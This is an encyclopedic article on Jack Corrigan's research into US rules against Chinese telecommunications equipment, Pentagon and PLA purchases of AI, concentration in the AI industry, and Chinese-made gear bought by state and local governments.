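# Jack Corrigan on AI procurement and Chinese technology in US supply chains

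## Corrigan's career and the federal rules on foreign technology up to 2021

Jack Corrigan is an American policy analyst who studies how the US government buys technology and which technology it should keep out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists him as a non-resident fellow. He was previously a senior research analyst there, and before that a reporter. His research on procurement covers how the government, chiefly the military, buys artificial intelligence and other new technology. It also covers the phones, cameras, radios and network equipment that schools, hospitals, prisons and city offices kept buying from Chinese companies after the federal government had judged such equipment too risky for its own agencies. Corrigan and his co-authors call these goods, together with software and maintenance, information and communications technology and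 services (ICTS).

Corrigan earned degrees in journalism and economics at Northwestern University. According to Defense One, he wrote for several publications around his hometown of Chicago before he joined Nextgov, a news site about federal technology, in 2017. He covered technology and cybersecurity policy there, then collaborated on a book about recent trends in the US political economy. He was a research analyst at CSET in October 2022 and a senior research analyst by February 2024, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. His CSET research also covers technical talent, patents from federally funded research and competition policy.

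Some of Corrigan's Nextgov stories covered subjects he later researched. In November 2019 he reported from a conference panel where federal security officials described how little agencies knew about their own suppliers. Michele Iversen, who directed risk assessment at the Defense Department, said supply chain security was about where cybersecurity had been 15 or 20 years earlier. *Supply Chain Security Requires Acquisition Reform, Security Experts Say* (2019) described avoiding a notorious company such as Huawei as the easy part of securing the supply chain. Hundreds of thousands of firms sell to the government, those firms have suppliers of their own, and buyers often cannot tell which to trust. Iversen thought the Pentagon vetted the vendors of weapons systems well and the vendors of ordinary goods less carefully. She wanted agencies to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists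 the components inside a program, and to keep tools from state-owned foreign companies out of critical operations.

Another of his Nextgov stories concerned a Homeland Security program that scans federal networks. The program's manager said that before agencies had its tools, they knew about only four of every seven devices connected to their systems. An agency that doesn't know what is connected to its network will struggle to obey even a clear ban on particular makes of equipment. Corrigan also covered the search by the Pentagon's Joint AI Center for a contractor to put its development platform in the cloud, and a list of the coming year's contracts from the Pentagon's information technology agency, 12 of them worth more than $100 million each.

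### Why Washington came to distrust Chinese suppliers

American suspicion of Chinese equipment predates the bans. Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios (2022) note that the State Department stopped using Lenovo computers on classified networks in 2006 because of the company's ties to the Chinese government. Their CSET study, *Banned in D.C.*, gives the fullest account of the federal rules. Sergio Fontanez worked at the law firm Holland & Knight. Michael Kratsios had been the White House's chief technology officer and the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering.

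The public case against Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, took shape in October 2012, when the House intelligence committee published an investigation of them. The committee warned that the companies gave Chinese intelligence "a wealth of opportunities" to plant malicious hardware or software in critical networks. Such an implant is one form of backdoor, a hidden way into a product, built in deliberately so that an outsider can spy on its user or disrupt the user's network. A company can do little to disprove that such opportunities exist. Huawei answered that it had cooperated openly and had offered the committee many documents. It suspected that the report's only purpose was to "impede competition" and keep Chinese firms out of the American market, as Out-Law reported at the time.

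China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 made the warning harder to dismiss. In the translation that Corrigan and colleagues quote, it requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" in accordance with the law. The clause does not mention backdoors, but American officials inferred that if the Chinese Communist Party can call on any company for help, it can order a manufacturer to build one, so the manufacturer's good intentions do not protect foreign customers.

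In 2018 Huawei was the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment and its second-largest smartphone maker, and in some of its markets it had no viable American competitor. Two other Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, dominated the surveillance camera market. Concern about these companies was therefore partly economic, since a country that depends on a rival for its networks gives that rival leverage even if nobody tampers with the equipment.

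In late 2017 Congress barred the Defense Department from using Huawei and ZTE products in certain critical systems, including those for missile defense and nuclear command. In February 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the two companies' equipment could let Beijing steal or alter information. The Pentagon then stopped shops on military bases from selling their phones and modems. That December Canadian officers arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, on an American warrant. The charge was financial fraud, though the arrest came during the wider campaign against her company.

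There was less public evidence of spying than the number of warnings might suggest. Corrigan and his co-authors accept that China has used its technology exports for surveillance abroad, and cite the theft of data from the African Union's headquarters over several years, in which investigators implicated Huawei equipment. Security researchers had also found weaknesses in products from Huawei, Hikvision and others. It is unclear whether anyone put them there on government orders, since ordinary programming errors can cause the same weaknesses. Corrigan and his co-authors add that conventional hacking is often easier than planting a backdoor, and that a company caught planting one would risk its sales around the world. They also see a danger in the people who install and service the equipment, because a compromised technician with broad access to a network can do harm even if the product has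 no flaws.

### Four federal instruments

Before 2018, the US government could control exports and screen foreign investment in American companies, but it had no general system for controlling foreign technology entering the country. Congress and the White House built one between 2018 and 2021 through separate measures, which differ in who decides, whom the decision binds and what it forbids.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
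|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (August 2018) | Congress, which named five companies; national security officials may add others | Federal agencies and, through them, their contractors | Buying the companies' equipment, contracting with firms that use it, and paying for it with federal grants or loans |
| SECURE Technology Act, Title 2 (December 2018) | Each agency for its own contracts; for wider orders, the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of defense and homeland security | Federal agencies | Whatever an order specifies: new purchases, continued use, or both |
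| ICTS rule (executive order May 2019, interim rule January 2021) | The Commerce Department | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Transactions with foreign adversaries that pose an undue or unacceptable risk |
| Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act (2020) | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which keeps a list of suppliers | Recipients of FCC subsidies | Spending the subsidies on equipment and services from listed suppliers |

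Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 is the bluntest and best known of the four. It names Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera, and its two main prohibitions took effect a year apart. Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, covers the government's own purchases. Unless an exception or a waiver applies, an agency may not buy equipment, systems or services that use the five companies' telecommunications products as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology (Simmons 2020, *UPDATED Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act*). The ban also covers the companies' subsidiaries.

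Part B, which is much broader, followed on August 13, 2020. It forbids agencies to sign, extend or renew a contract with any entity that uses such equipment, according to the interim rule quoted in *Long Awaited Controversial NDAA Section 889 Rule on Huawei ZTE*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. This applies even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract, so a company that sells desks to a federal agency can run afoul of Part B by using Huawei routers in its own offices. The federal government buys more than $100 billion of information technology a year from thousands of companies, along with many other things, so Part B makes Section 889 apply to a large part of American business.

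The government relies mostly on contractors to certify their own compliance. Those who break the rule risk penalties, exclusion from federal contracts or prosecution. Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the law took effect, so Section 889 is not a complete ban on using the five companies' products. Corrigan and his co-authors criticized this gap and the lack of any way to remove a company from the list without a new act of Congress.

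Government officials also had doubts about banning companies one at a time. Grant Schneider, then the federal chief information security officer, supported the bans on Huawei, ZTE and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, but called them "whack-a-mole solutions" at an industry event in April 2019. By then he chaired a new body that was meant to improve on this approach. His main example, according to Nextgov's *Federal CISO Wants To Move Beyond 'Whack-a-Mole' Supply Chain Security* (2019), was the Kaspersky ban, which officials had based entirely on public information. He said they might have acted several years sooner if they had had easier access to classified material.

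The new body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), was created by the SECURE Technology Act, which the president signed on December 21, 2018, according to Inside Global Tech's *Jumping to Exclusions* (2019). The act combined three bills. The Congressional Record shows the council's provisions alongside plans for a security vulnerability policy and a "bug bounty" program at the Department of Homeland Security, under which the department pays outsiders who find flaws.

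Title 2 of the act lets a single agency withhold a contract from a vendor that it considers a supply chain risk, provided that it explains why and lets the vendor respond. Under the same title, the FASC collects and shares information about risky products and can recommend action across the government. It may propose an exclusion order, which stops future purchases, or a removal order, which requires agencies to remove equipment they already have. The company also receives the reasons for the recommendation and a chance to respond. The recommendation then goes to the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of defense and homeland security, who decide whether to issue a binding order.

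Kaspersky had sued over its ban, alleging among other things that the government had violated its constitutional rights by acting before the company could defend itself. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Corrigan (2024) described the later procedures, which include the right to respond, as an attempt to avoid a repeat. The procedures also caused delay. The FASC's powers became final only in August 2021, almost three years after the act, and it had issued no orders when Corrigan testified. Orders under the act can be more precise than Section 889 because they can name one product, or one use of it, without restricting others. For example, an agency could ban a foreign camera from a weapons laboratory but allow it in a parking lot.

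Neither law governs a business with no federal contracts or a city spending its own money, but the ICTS rule can. It began with a May 2019 executive order, and the Commerce Department published an interim version in January 2021. The department may review, block or unwind a transaction that involves a foreign adversary and poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security. The rule names six adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The American party can be a person, a company or a government. The interim rule covered critical infrastructure, networking systems, widely used services that host personal data, widely used applications, surveillance systems, and emerging technology such as AI and quantum computing.

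The ICTS rule gives the Commerce Department unusual power over ordinary purchases. Treasury sanctions can have a similar effect, because Americans may not do business with anyone on the main sanctions list, but in 2022 that list contained 155 Chinese entities and none of the five companies in Section 889. Corrigan and his co-authors compared the new rule with the screening of foreign investment, where the responsible committee handled an average of 152 cases a year between 2008 and 2020. They estimated that the ICTS rule might bring thousands of transactions a day before the Commerce Department, perhaps tens of thousands. The comparison is a little unfair, since the department can choose which transactions to examine, but it shows why the rule's effect depends heavily on staff and priorities, and why the number of products that will disappear from the market is hard to predict from the text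 alone.

The fourth instrument works through subsidies. The FCC, which regulates communications, distributes money to hundreds of public and private organizations, and the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020 requires it to list suppliers that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The act has the commission rely on findings by other parts of the government, including the definition in Section 889. By October 2022 this "covered list" held the five Section 889 companies, four other Chinese telecommunications firms and Kaspersky. The act forbids using the subsidies to buy from listed firms. Corrigan's testimony describes the ban more broadly, as forbidding recipients of FCC funds to buy from those firms.

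The same act dealt with equipment already in place, which Section 889 had not addressed. It set up a program, known as "rip and replace," to reimburse small telecommunications providers for removing and replacing risky equipment. Congress gave the program about $1.9 billion in 2020, initially for equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but this soon proved too little.

In June 2021 the FCC proposed to go beyond subsidies by refusing new equipment authorizations to companies on the covered list. Almost every product that can emit a radio signal, from mobile phones to Bluetooth devices, needs the commission's authorization before it can be sold in the United States. The proposal would therefore close the American market to most of these companies' new products, regardless of who bought or paid for them. The commission adopted a version of it in November 2022, but models that already had authorization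 stayed legal to buy and sell.

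## How the military buys AI: studies and arguments from 2021 to 2026

Section 889 and the related laws dealt with technology that the government wanted to keep out, but the Pentagon also struggled to get commercial software that it wanted into service. In *Ending Innovation Tourism* (2021), Melissa Flagg and Corrigan blamed this on how the Defense Department was organized. Flagg was a senior fellow at CSET, and Corrigan had joined as a research analyst that year.

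The military used to pay for much of the research behind its technology. In 1960 about a third of the world's research money went to American national defense. By 2018 the federal government supplied only 22 percent of research funding in the United States, and less than half of that was for defense. Many of the best digital products by then came from companies that had little reason to sell to the Pentagon. The military can take years to settle its requirements, sign a contract and evaluate what it receives, and a startup may run out of money while it waits.

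The Pentagon responded by creating innovation offices, which look for commercial technology firms and help them start working with the military. The best known, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. By March 2021, the research organization MITRE listed 28 Defense Department bodies with similar missions. DIU gives a company a research contract to build and test a prototype. If it works, other parts of the military may offer a larger contract. The process usually takes one to two years, and DIU advertised that speed to companies.

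### Why innovation offices did not change the major weapons

The purchase of a destroyer shows where these offices fell short. The ship carries many systems, such as its radar, each with many components. The Pentagon contracts with one company, the prime contractor, for the ship or the radar and leaves that company to find the components. Most of the biggest purchases are programs of record, acquisition programs with their own funds from Congress. The officials who run them answer for delivering on time, on budget and to specification, so they tend to choose primes they know. The primes in turn choose subcontractors they know, because nobody in this chain gains much by taking a chance on a startup.

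Innovation offices stood outside the chain. They were funded with research money, and their directors reported to research officials, with separate budgets and legal authority. An office could pay for a prototype, but it could not place a large order for the finished product or tell a program manager to use it in the next radar. It worked with whichever military customers volunteered. Flagg and Corrigan compared the offices to tourists who buy a few souvenirs in each town and move on. A young company could end up with one or two small research contracts and no steady buyer. Officials call the gap between development money and a place in a program of record the "valley of death," according to a 2021 news article on CSET's website.

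The products that did get through were often additions to equipment the military already had. Such additions can make a system harder to maintain and give hackers new ways in. Flagg and Corrigan thought engineers should develop components together with the ship or aircraft that will carry them, much as a carmaker improves a car before it leaves the assembly line. They acknowledged that developing components separately can work for cheap, replaceable things with few connections to other equipment, such as small commercial drones.

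In fiscal year 2021 the Pentagon's acquisition budget was about $248 billion, of which $137 billion was for procurement and $111 billion for research, development and testing. The science and technology accounts that paid for most innovation offices held $16.9 billion. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) received $66.9 million, less than 0.03 percent of the acquisition budget. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, the Pentagon paid its vendors $1.86 trillion. More than half went to 25 companies, and about a third, $630 billion, went to Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman.

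Comparing budgets is slightly unfair to DIU, which exists to start projects that other buyers then pay for, and Flagg and Corrigan did not think more money would solve the problem. The number of products that reached military buyers is harder to establish, because the offices published little about what they had developed or who had bought it. From public material, including DIU's annual report for 2020, Flagg and Corrigan inferred that a limited number of technologies had reached large-scale procurement and that only a fraction of those were in use in the field. DIU's director, Michael Brown, had said in 2020 that his organization was "just scratching the surface."

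They did not expect Congress to overhaul the acquisition system within a decade, so their three proposals left it in place. They wanted Pentagon leaders to set explicit goals for innovation, say what each office must contribute, and give outside companies a single point of entry. They also wanted "safe spaces" where startups and prime contractors could work together, such as research consortia, jointly funded prize contests, and training programs run by the primes. Many small companies feared that a prime would steal their intellectual property, while primes found newcomers unrealistic about specifications, profits and schedules.

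The remaining proposal, which Corrigan called the most critical, would require innovation offices to put what they learn about the market into a shared database. Program managers would have to use it when they write requirements, or explain in writing why they had not. A small office cannot brief every manager in person, because about a thousand programs of record are running at any time. However, a written explanation is easy to produce, and a busy manager could treat it as one more form in a process that already has too many. Flagg and Corrigan anticipated this, and wanted the Pentagon to count cooperation in evaluations and promotions for both innovation office staff and program managers.

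The diagnosis was not very controversial. Breaking Defense's *To Transform Tech, DoD Must Stop Being An 'Innovation Tourist'* noted that some members of Congress recognized many of the same problems, including Jim Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on military technology. Flagg and Corrigan shared doubts about whether modest remedies could work. The Pentagon still allocated money through a 60-year-old budgeting process and could rarely change a program's requirements once work had begun. Unless that changed, they wrote, military equipment would keep lagging behind the state of the art.

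### What the American and Chinese militaries bought

The spending totals in *Ending Innovation Tourism* cover everything the Pentagon buys, from ships to catering. Konaev and colleagues (2023), a CSET team that included Corrigan, looked at AI alone in *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*. They collected procurement records that the Defense Department and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published between April and November 2020, and sorted the purchases into seven areas:

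- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

The two militaries gave similar attention to similar uses of AI, above all vehicles and surveillance. Neither appeared to spend much on it for command and control, though the team warned that its data and method might explain this.

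The American records contained 300 AI contracts with 249 vendors. Only 36 vendors won more than one contract, and eight won three or more. Most of the others were small, specialized defense companies. In China, 102 vendors won 119 contracts, and universities received 14 percent of them, compared with 3 percent in the United States.

This offers only limited reassurance to anyone worried about the five giant contractors, because a count of contracts gives a $50,000 study the same weight as a large system and may miss AI that a prime contractor builds into an aircraft under a general contract. In the American data, 213 of the 249 vendors won exactly one contract, which is also roughly what innovation tourism would produce. Eight months is too short a period to tell whether those companies later won more.

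Konaev and colleagues acknowledged that the pandemic had disrupted supply chains during those months, that many purchases did not fit any of the seven areas, and that the two countries have very different procurement systems. The totals also depend on what counts as an AI contract. An earlier CSET study of Chinese records from 2020 analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts, almost three times as many, from a sample of more than 66,000 records.

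CSET researchers have since assembled a much larger collection of Chinese award notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and read the notices, and checked a sample by hand. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations and studied the 338 that had won two or more.

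Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors," companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes did. But state-owned companies received $242.9 million, with an average contract of $747,340, while nontraditional vendors received $100.8 million, with an average of $170,048. The 2020 records therefore correctly showed a wide spread of vendors but gave an incomplete picture, because China's military buys AI from many small firms but gives the larger contracts to its old state suppliers.

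McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, about the same share as the other groups, and took this as a sign of real competition. The figure deserves some caution because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, and the researchers included only organizations that had won at least twice, which leaves out companies that bid and always lost.

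China's military published 1,039 AI-related procurement notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. The notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over the two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. These figures exclude classified purchases.

The later documents also cast doubt on the impression from 2020 that AI for command and control attracted little interest. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to learn what AI the PLA wanted for command, communications, intelligence and targeting. The requests show only what the PLA hoped to buy, but some contracts were for similar technology. In January 2024, for instance, Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth about $167,000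 to develop an "intelligent decision control system" that combines human and machine judgment.

### Corrigan's case against relying on a few AI companies

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on 'Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition'* (2025), Corrigan recalled that AI was a niche field with many small firms when he started at CSET. He began to worry about concentration a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, partly as cloud computing credits, in return for a share of profits and an exclusive license to use OpenAI's models in its own products. Corrigan reasoned that if the most successful startup in the field could not afford to stay independent, other startups had little chance.

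In October 2024 President Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI, which Corrigan thought made matters worse. It concentrated on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, and called for public investment, faster permits for AI infrastructure, and protection for institutions large enough to develop such models. In his December 2024 DefenseScoop article, *America goes all-in on Big AI*, Corrigan wrote that frontier models need so much computing power that agencies might struggle to run them on the government's fragmented networks, and that smaller models also have military uses.

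Corrigan's main objection was that the policy could lock the country into one expensive method. AI developers had found that larger models trained on more data with more computing power perform better, but only a handful of companies could pay to build them. High costs would normally push those companies to look for a cheaper method, but government subsidies for infrastructure would let them put off the search. American export controls denied Chinese developers the best chips, which gave them a strong reason to find a more efficient method first. Corrigan advised the incoming Trump administration to fund research into other approaches and to use antitrust law and regulation to keep the market open.

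Corrigan wrote that the strategy of scale "may be running out of track" and that many experts thought current techniques were near their limits. Models from the leading developers have instead improved very quickly since then. His point about dependence would hold even if the large companies kept producing better models, but this progress makes the dependence look more worthwhile than it did in 2024.

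The part of the argument about China seemed to come true within weeks, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that rivaled leading American ones at a lower reported cost. In a Newsweek response quoted in CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk?*, Corrigan and Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow, wrote that Washington could restrict Chinese access to hardware but "cannot control the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers." They concluded that huge spending on infrastructure might not be the only way to lead in AI, and that China was closer to the United States than people had assumed. The model's actual cost is less certain. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reported that critics accused DeepSeek of dishonesty in claiming to have spent only $6 million on training.

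Corrigan (2025) made the argument most fully in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. He identified four things AI developers need that large technology companies largely control: computing power, data, access to the most capable models, and channels for reaching customers, such as app stores and office software. Computing power is the clearest case. In early 2024, Amazon held 31 percent of the world's cloud market, Microsoft 24 percent and Google 11 percent. These companies rent computers to AI startups and also sell AI products that compete with the startups' own. Startups that want to switch providers face technical obstacles and exit fees.

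Corrigan used the Pentagon's experience to connect this to national security. Defense officials had complained for years that mergers in the industry left them dependent on a few large prime contractors, which had fallen behind commercial firms in many technologies and had less reason to offer good terms. He expected similar trouble if AI suppliers merged. When many organizations use the same product, a single fault can also disrupt many of them at once. In July 2024 a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. Companies also have their own interests, and some American AI firms kept close ties to China and lobbied against controls on its AI industry.

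Government purchasing is a small part of Corrigan's proposals. He wanted agencies to use procurement programs and grants to give developers a financial reason to keep making open models, which anyone can download and modify. He did not think open models would be enough, because a dominant company may release one to draw outside developers into its own products. Most of his proposals would intervene in the market directly. The government could require cloud services to work together, ban exit fees, set up a public cloud, or force the largest companies to separate their cloud businesses from their other businesses.

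### The case for the large companies

Corrigan's opponents hold that only very large companies can compete with state-backed Chinese firms, and that antitrust cases and regulation would weaken America's best asset. He cites Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies among those who have made such arguments. He concedes that the large companies and their partners build some of the most advanced models in the world, and that American leadership in AI would almost certainly suffer if they declined. But he argues that even a forced breakup would leave most of their capacity in the American economy.

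One can also argue that the market is already competitive. A startup released ChatGPT, and several well-funded companies were soon competing to build the best model. Corrigan himself notes that newer cloud services such as CoreWeave, and the revival of Oracle's, suggest that the industry is easier to enter than some experts believed. The economic research he relies on also describes an inverted U, in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because thin profits leave less money for research and rivals copy new ideas quickly. Whether more competition would increase innovation in AI therefore depends on where the industry sits on that curve, which his report does not measure.

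Corrigan treats DeepSeek as proof that large American companies had grown complacent. But a newcomer's ability to match them with fewer resources also suggests that their control over computing power is weaker than he feared.

Corrigan said on the conference call that "a lot of this report is just kind of speculating" about how companies could use their power, though it had a few concrete examples, mostly from the deals over computing. Many of the relevant contracts are secret, so he wanted more disclosure as a first step.

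### NSPM-11 and buying from several vendors

On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to review and update their procurement processes so they could bring in advanced models quickly.

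The new policy seems close to Corrigan's view on the number of suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says the Biden memorandum "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies" and promises advanced models from multiple vendors. Agencies are to adapt both open-source and commercial AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. Corrigan had pointed to a similar practice in government cloud purchasing, where many agencies require a system to run on more than one provider.

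Buying from several vendors protects the military if any one of them fails or behaves badly. It does less about the concentration Corrigan described further down the supply chain. If several of the eight companies rent computing power from the same cloud provider, one outage or price rise could affect them all. The order to bring in the most advanced models also favors companies that can afford to build them. Corrigan made the same complaint about Biden's policy.

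Trump also used contract terms to address dependence on suppliers. According to the law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must use clauses that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems the agencies rely on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell expects this requirement to affect companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency that drops suppliers for this reason will have fewer to choose from, which works against the aim of having many.

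Civilian agencies buy AI under separate guidance. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told them in memorandum M-25-22 to guard against dependence on a single vendor, for example by writing contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere. Corrigan recommended similar portability and interoperability requirements a month later, but he wanted the government to impose them on the whole market, not just on the companies that sign its contracts.

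Faster purchasing addresses one of the complaints in *Ending Innovation Tourism*, that startups must wait years for a contract. But an agency can add a model to a classified network without changing any program of record. The program manager and the prime contractor still largely decide whether AI goes into the next destroyer or its radar.

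## Chinese equipment in state and local government: the 2022 study

Section 889 left school districts, city offices and state universities free to spend their own money on equipment from the five Chinese companies it named. Kratsios told Fox News that he had heard anecdotes about such spending for several years, but that nobody had measured it. He, Corrigan and Fontanez tried to do so in *Banned in D.C.*, which CSET published on October 26, 2022.

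Corrigan and colleagues identify three kinds of risk from foreign equipment: backdoors, compromised technicians and economic dependence on a rival. Supporters of the bans had mostly talked about backdoors. The authors acknowledge in the main text that the known flaws may be ordinary bugs. In a footnote, however, they write that researchers have found backdoors in Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision products, though there is no public proof that the Chinese government used them. The main text's more cautious claim is easier to defend on the public evidence.

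The authors concede that replacement equipment could have bugs and backdoors of its own. If the known flaws in Chinese equipment are ordinary bugs, a Korean or Canadian camera may have similar ones, and the reason to treat Chinese equipment differently is China's legal power over its companies and their staff. Economic dependence on China is a problem for the United States, but it gives a single school little reason to change suppliers, because one school's order hardly affects the market.

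The authors had two reasons to think that local networks matter to national security. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had breached at least six state governments between May 2021 and February 2022. An FBI investigation had also found that Huawei equipment near military bases could capture or disrupt communications about the US nuclear arsenal. The breaches only partly support their case, since they show that Chinese hackers want access to state networks but can get it without planting anything in the hardware.

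### What the purchasing records contained

The data came from GovSpend, a company that collects government purchasing records. The authors searched its database for the names Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera and got 10,028 line items, each recording one product or service on an order. They reviewed these by hand and removed 2,170 that had incomplete data, fell outside the years 2015 to 2021, came from other kinds of buyers, or involved products that Section 889 does not cover. Most of the discarded items were accessories such as camera mounts, chargers and phone cases. The authors then grouped the remaining items by buyer and order number, which produced 5,680 purchase orders.

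The count of buyers is a minimum, because GovSpend does not cover every public body and the documents it collects often leave out details. A search for five company names also misses equipment sold under other brands, such as cameras from Dahua's subsidiary Lorex. Corrigan called the number of buyers "a lowball estimate" in Route Fifty's *Public Entities in Nearly Every State Use Federally-Banned Foreign Tech, Report Says*. It is less clear that the dollar figures are too low, because the authors used retail values and did not subtract discounts or reimbursements.

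At least 1,681 public bodies in 49 states bought covered equipment or services, for a total of about $45.2 million. Only Vermont and Washington, D.C., had no purchases on record. Schools, colleges and universities made 4,283 purchases, about three-quarters of the total. They have many buildings that need networks and cameras, and the authors suspected that their purchasing officials knew less about security and paid more attention to price. Schools may also publish more detail about what they buy, so their share of the records could be larger than their share of the equipment.

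Most orders were small, for items such as Hikvision dome cameras, Hytera handheld radios and ZTE mobile hotspots. About half of the buyers, 858, appear only once. Nine organizations made at least 50 purchases each and together accounted for more than a third of the total. Two school districts in Arkansas each spent over $1 million on Hikvision surveillance systems.

A mid-size public university in Michigan spent $15.1 million on Huawei mobile network equipment and support, a third of all the spending in the study. The authors did not name the university, but Northern Michigan University fits the description. Light Reading's *Rise Broadband vaults 'rip and replace' program's Catch-22* reported that Northern Michigan had acknowledged owning Huawei equipment and had asked the FCC for money to replace it. The university's customer notice, *Rip and Replace Equipment Replacement*, lists several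 Huawei routers among the models it is retiring.

The annual figures show a decline after Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018.

| Year | Purchases | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 510 | $2.7 million |
| 2016 | 788 | $7.0 million |
| 2017 | 956 | $13.5 million |
| 2018 | 1,139 | $8.7 million |
| 2019 | 1,029 | $5.0 million |
| 2020 | 626 | $6.0 million |
| 2021 | 632 | $2.2 million |

Purchases fell by 45 percent between 2018 and 2021. The federal warnings may have discouraged buyers, but about four-fifths of the drop came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted schools and Part B of Section 889 took effect. The study does not separate these causes. Purchases stopped falling in 2021, and Corrigan said in Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022) that he had no indication that they had ended.

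The federal ban did not apply to the 1,681 organizations, so SC Media's *Forbidden Chinese tech still purchased by many US state, local governments* was wrong to state that they had "violated" it. About 40 percent of the purchases in the seven-year total took place before 2018, when there was no such ban. Another 40 percent, or 2,287 purchases, came in 2019 or later, and these are the best evidence that local buyers did not follow the federal government's lead.

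### Whether the number of buyers matters more than the money

The $45.2 million spent over seven years is tiny compared with what American governments spend on technology. But the authors argued that the number of buyers is "far more relevant to national security" than the amount spent, because an intruder can enter through any device and move from one system to the next. Kratsios told Fox News that a single piece of connected equipment could compromise a network.

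They are right that price is a poor measure of danger. A $90 camera on the same network as a hospital's patient records could do more harm than a $10,000 system connected to nothing else. But the number of buyers is also a poor measure, because it gives a town with one ZTE projector the same weight as a university with a whole Huawei mobile network. If the Michigan buyer was Northern Michigan University, spending is the better measure in that case. According to the university's *NMU Receives $27 Million in 'Rip and Replace Funding'*, its network provides internet service to 16,000 families.

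A better measure would count the connected devices and record what else is on their networks, but purchase orders do not contain that information. Some of the products may add little risk, since a school can use handheld radios without connecting them to its computers. The authors partly accept this point in their advice on replacing equipment, which says that a power station needs more protection than a university quad.

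### Why a school buys the cheaper camera

In August 2022 a basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90 on Amazon. The authors compared it with similar models from Hanwha of South Korea at $190, March Networks of Canada at $290 and Panasonic of Japan at $431. A school that needs 50 cameras would pay $4,500 for the Hikvision model and at least $9,500 for one of the others. The total bill would not double, because the school must pay for cabling and installation with any brand, but the extra $5,000 is still noticeable in a small budget.

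The school would see little benefit from that money. Federal officials had warned about the companies in general terms and rarely described a particular flaw or breach. Many districts have no security specialist to judge the warnings, and those that do have more urgent problems, such as ransomware. Much of the benefit would go to others, because federal officials worry mainly about espionage against the country rather than the loss of one school's files. Kratsios did not think anyone was acting in bad faith. He told Fox News it was "partially an education problem," and that the federal government also had to use the powers it already had.

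### The seller loophole and the five state measures

By October 2022, five states had restricted government purchases of Chinese equipment on national security grounds. Their measures differ mainly in whether they ban products or sellers.

| State | Measure | What it forbids | Target | Main weaknesses, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Directive, February 2019 | State agencies may not buy products of the five companies or Kaspersky, or work with vendors that use them. Agencies must also begin removing old equipment within 90 days. | Product | No money for replacements; a fixed list of companies; easy for a later governor to revoke |
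| Louisiana | Laws, 2020 and 2021 | State agencies and publicly funded schools and universities may not buy what Section 889 covers. | Product | As narrow, and as slow to change, as Section 889 |
| Texas | Law, June 2021 | State agencies may not give critical infrastructure contracts to companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. | Seller | Dealers can still sell the equipment |
| Georgia | Law, May 2022 | Companies "owned or operated" by the Chinese government may not bid for state contracts. | Seller | Dealers can still sell the equipment; unclear which companies it covers |
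| Florida | Executive order, September 2022 | State agencies may not buy or use technology that is restricted at the federal level, and must avoid technology from seven countries as far as feasible. | Product | Officials might ban a product on the word of one firm or expert |

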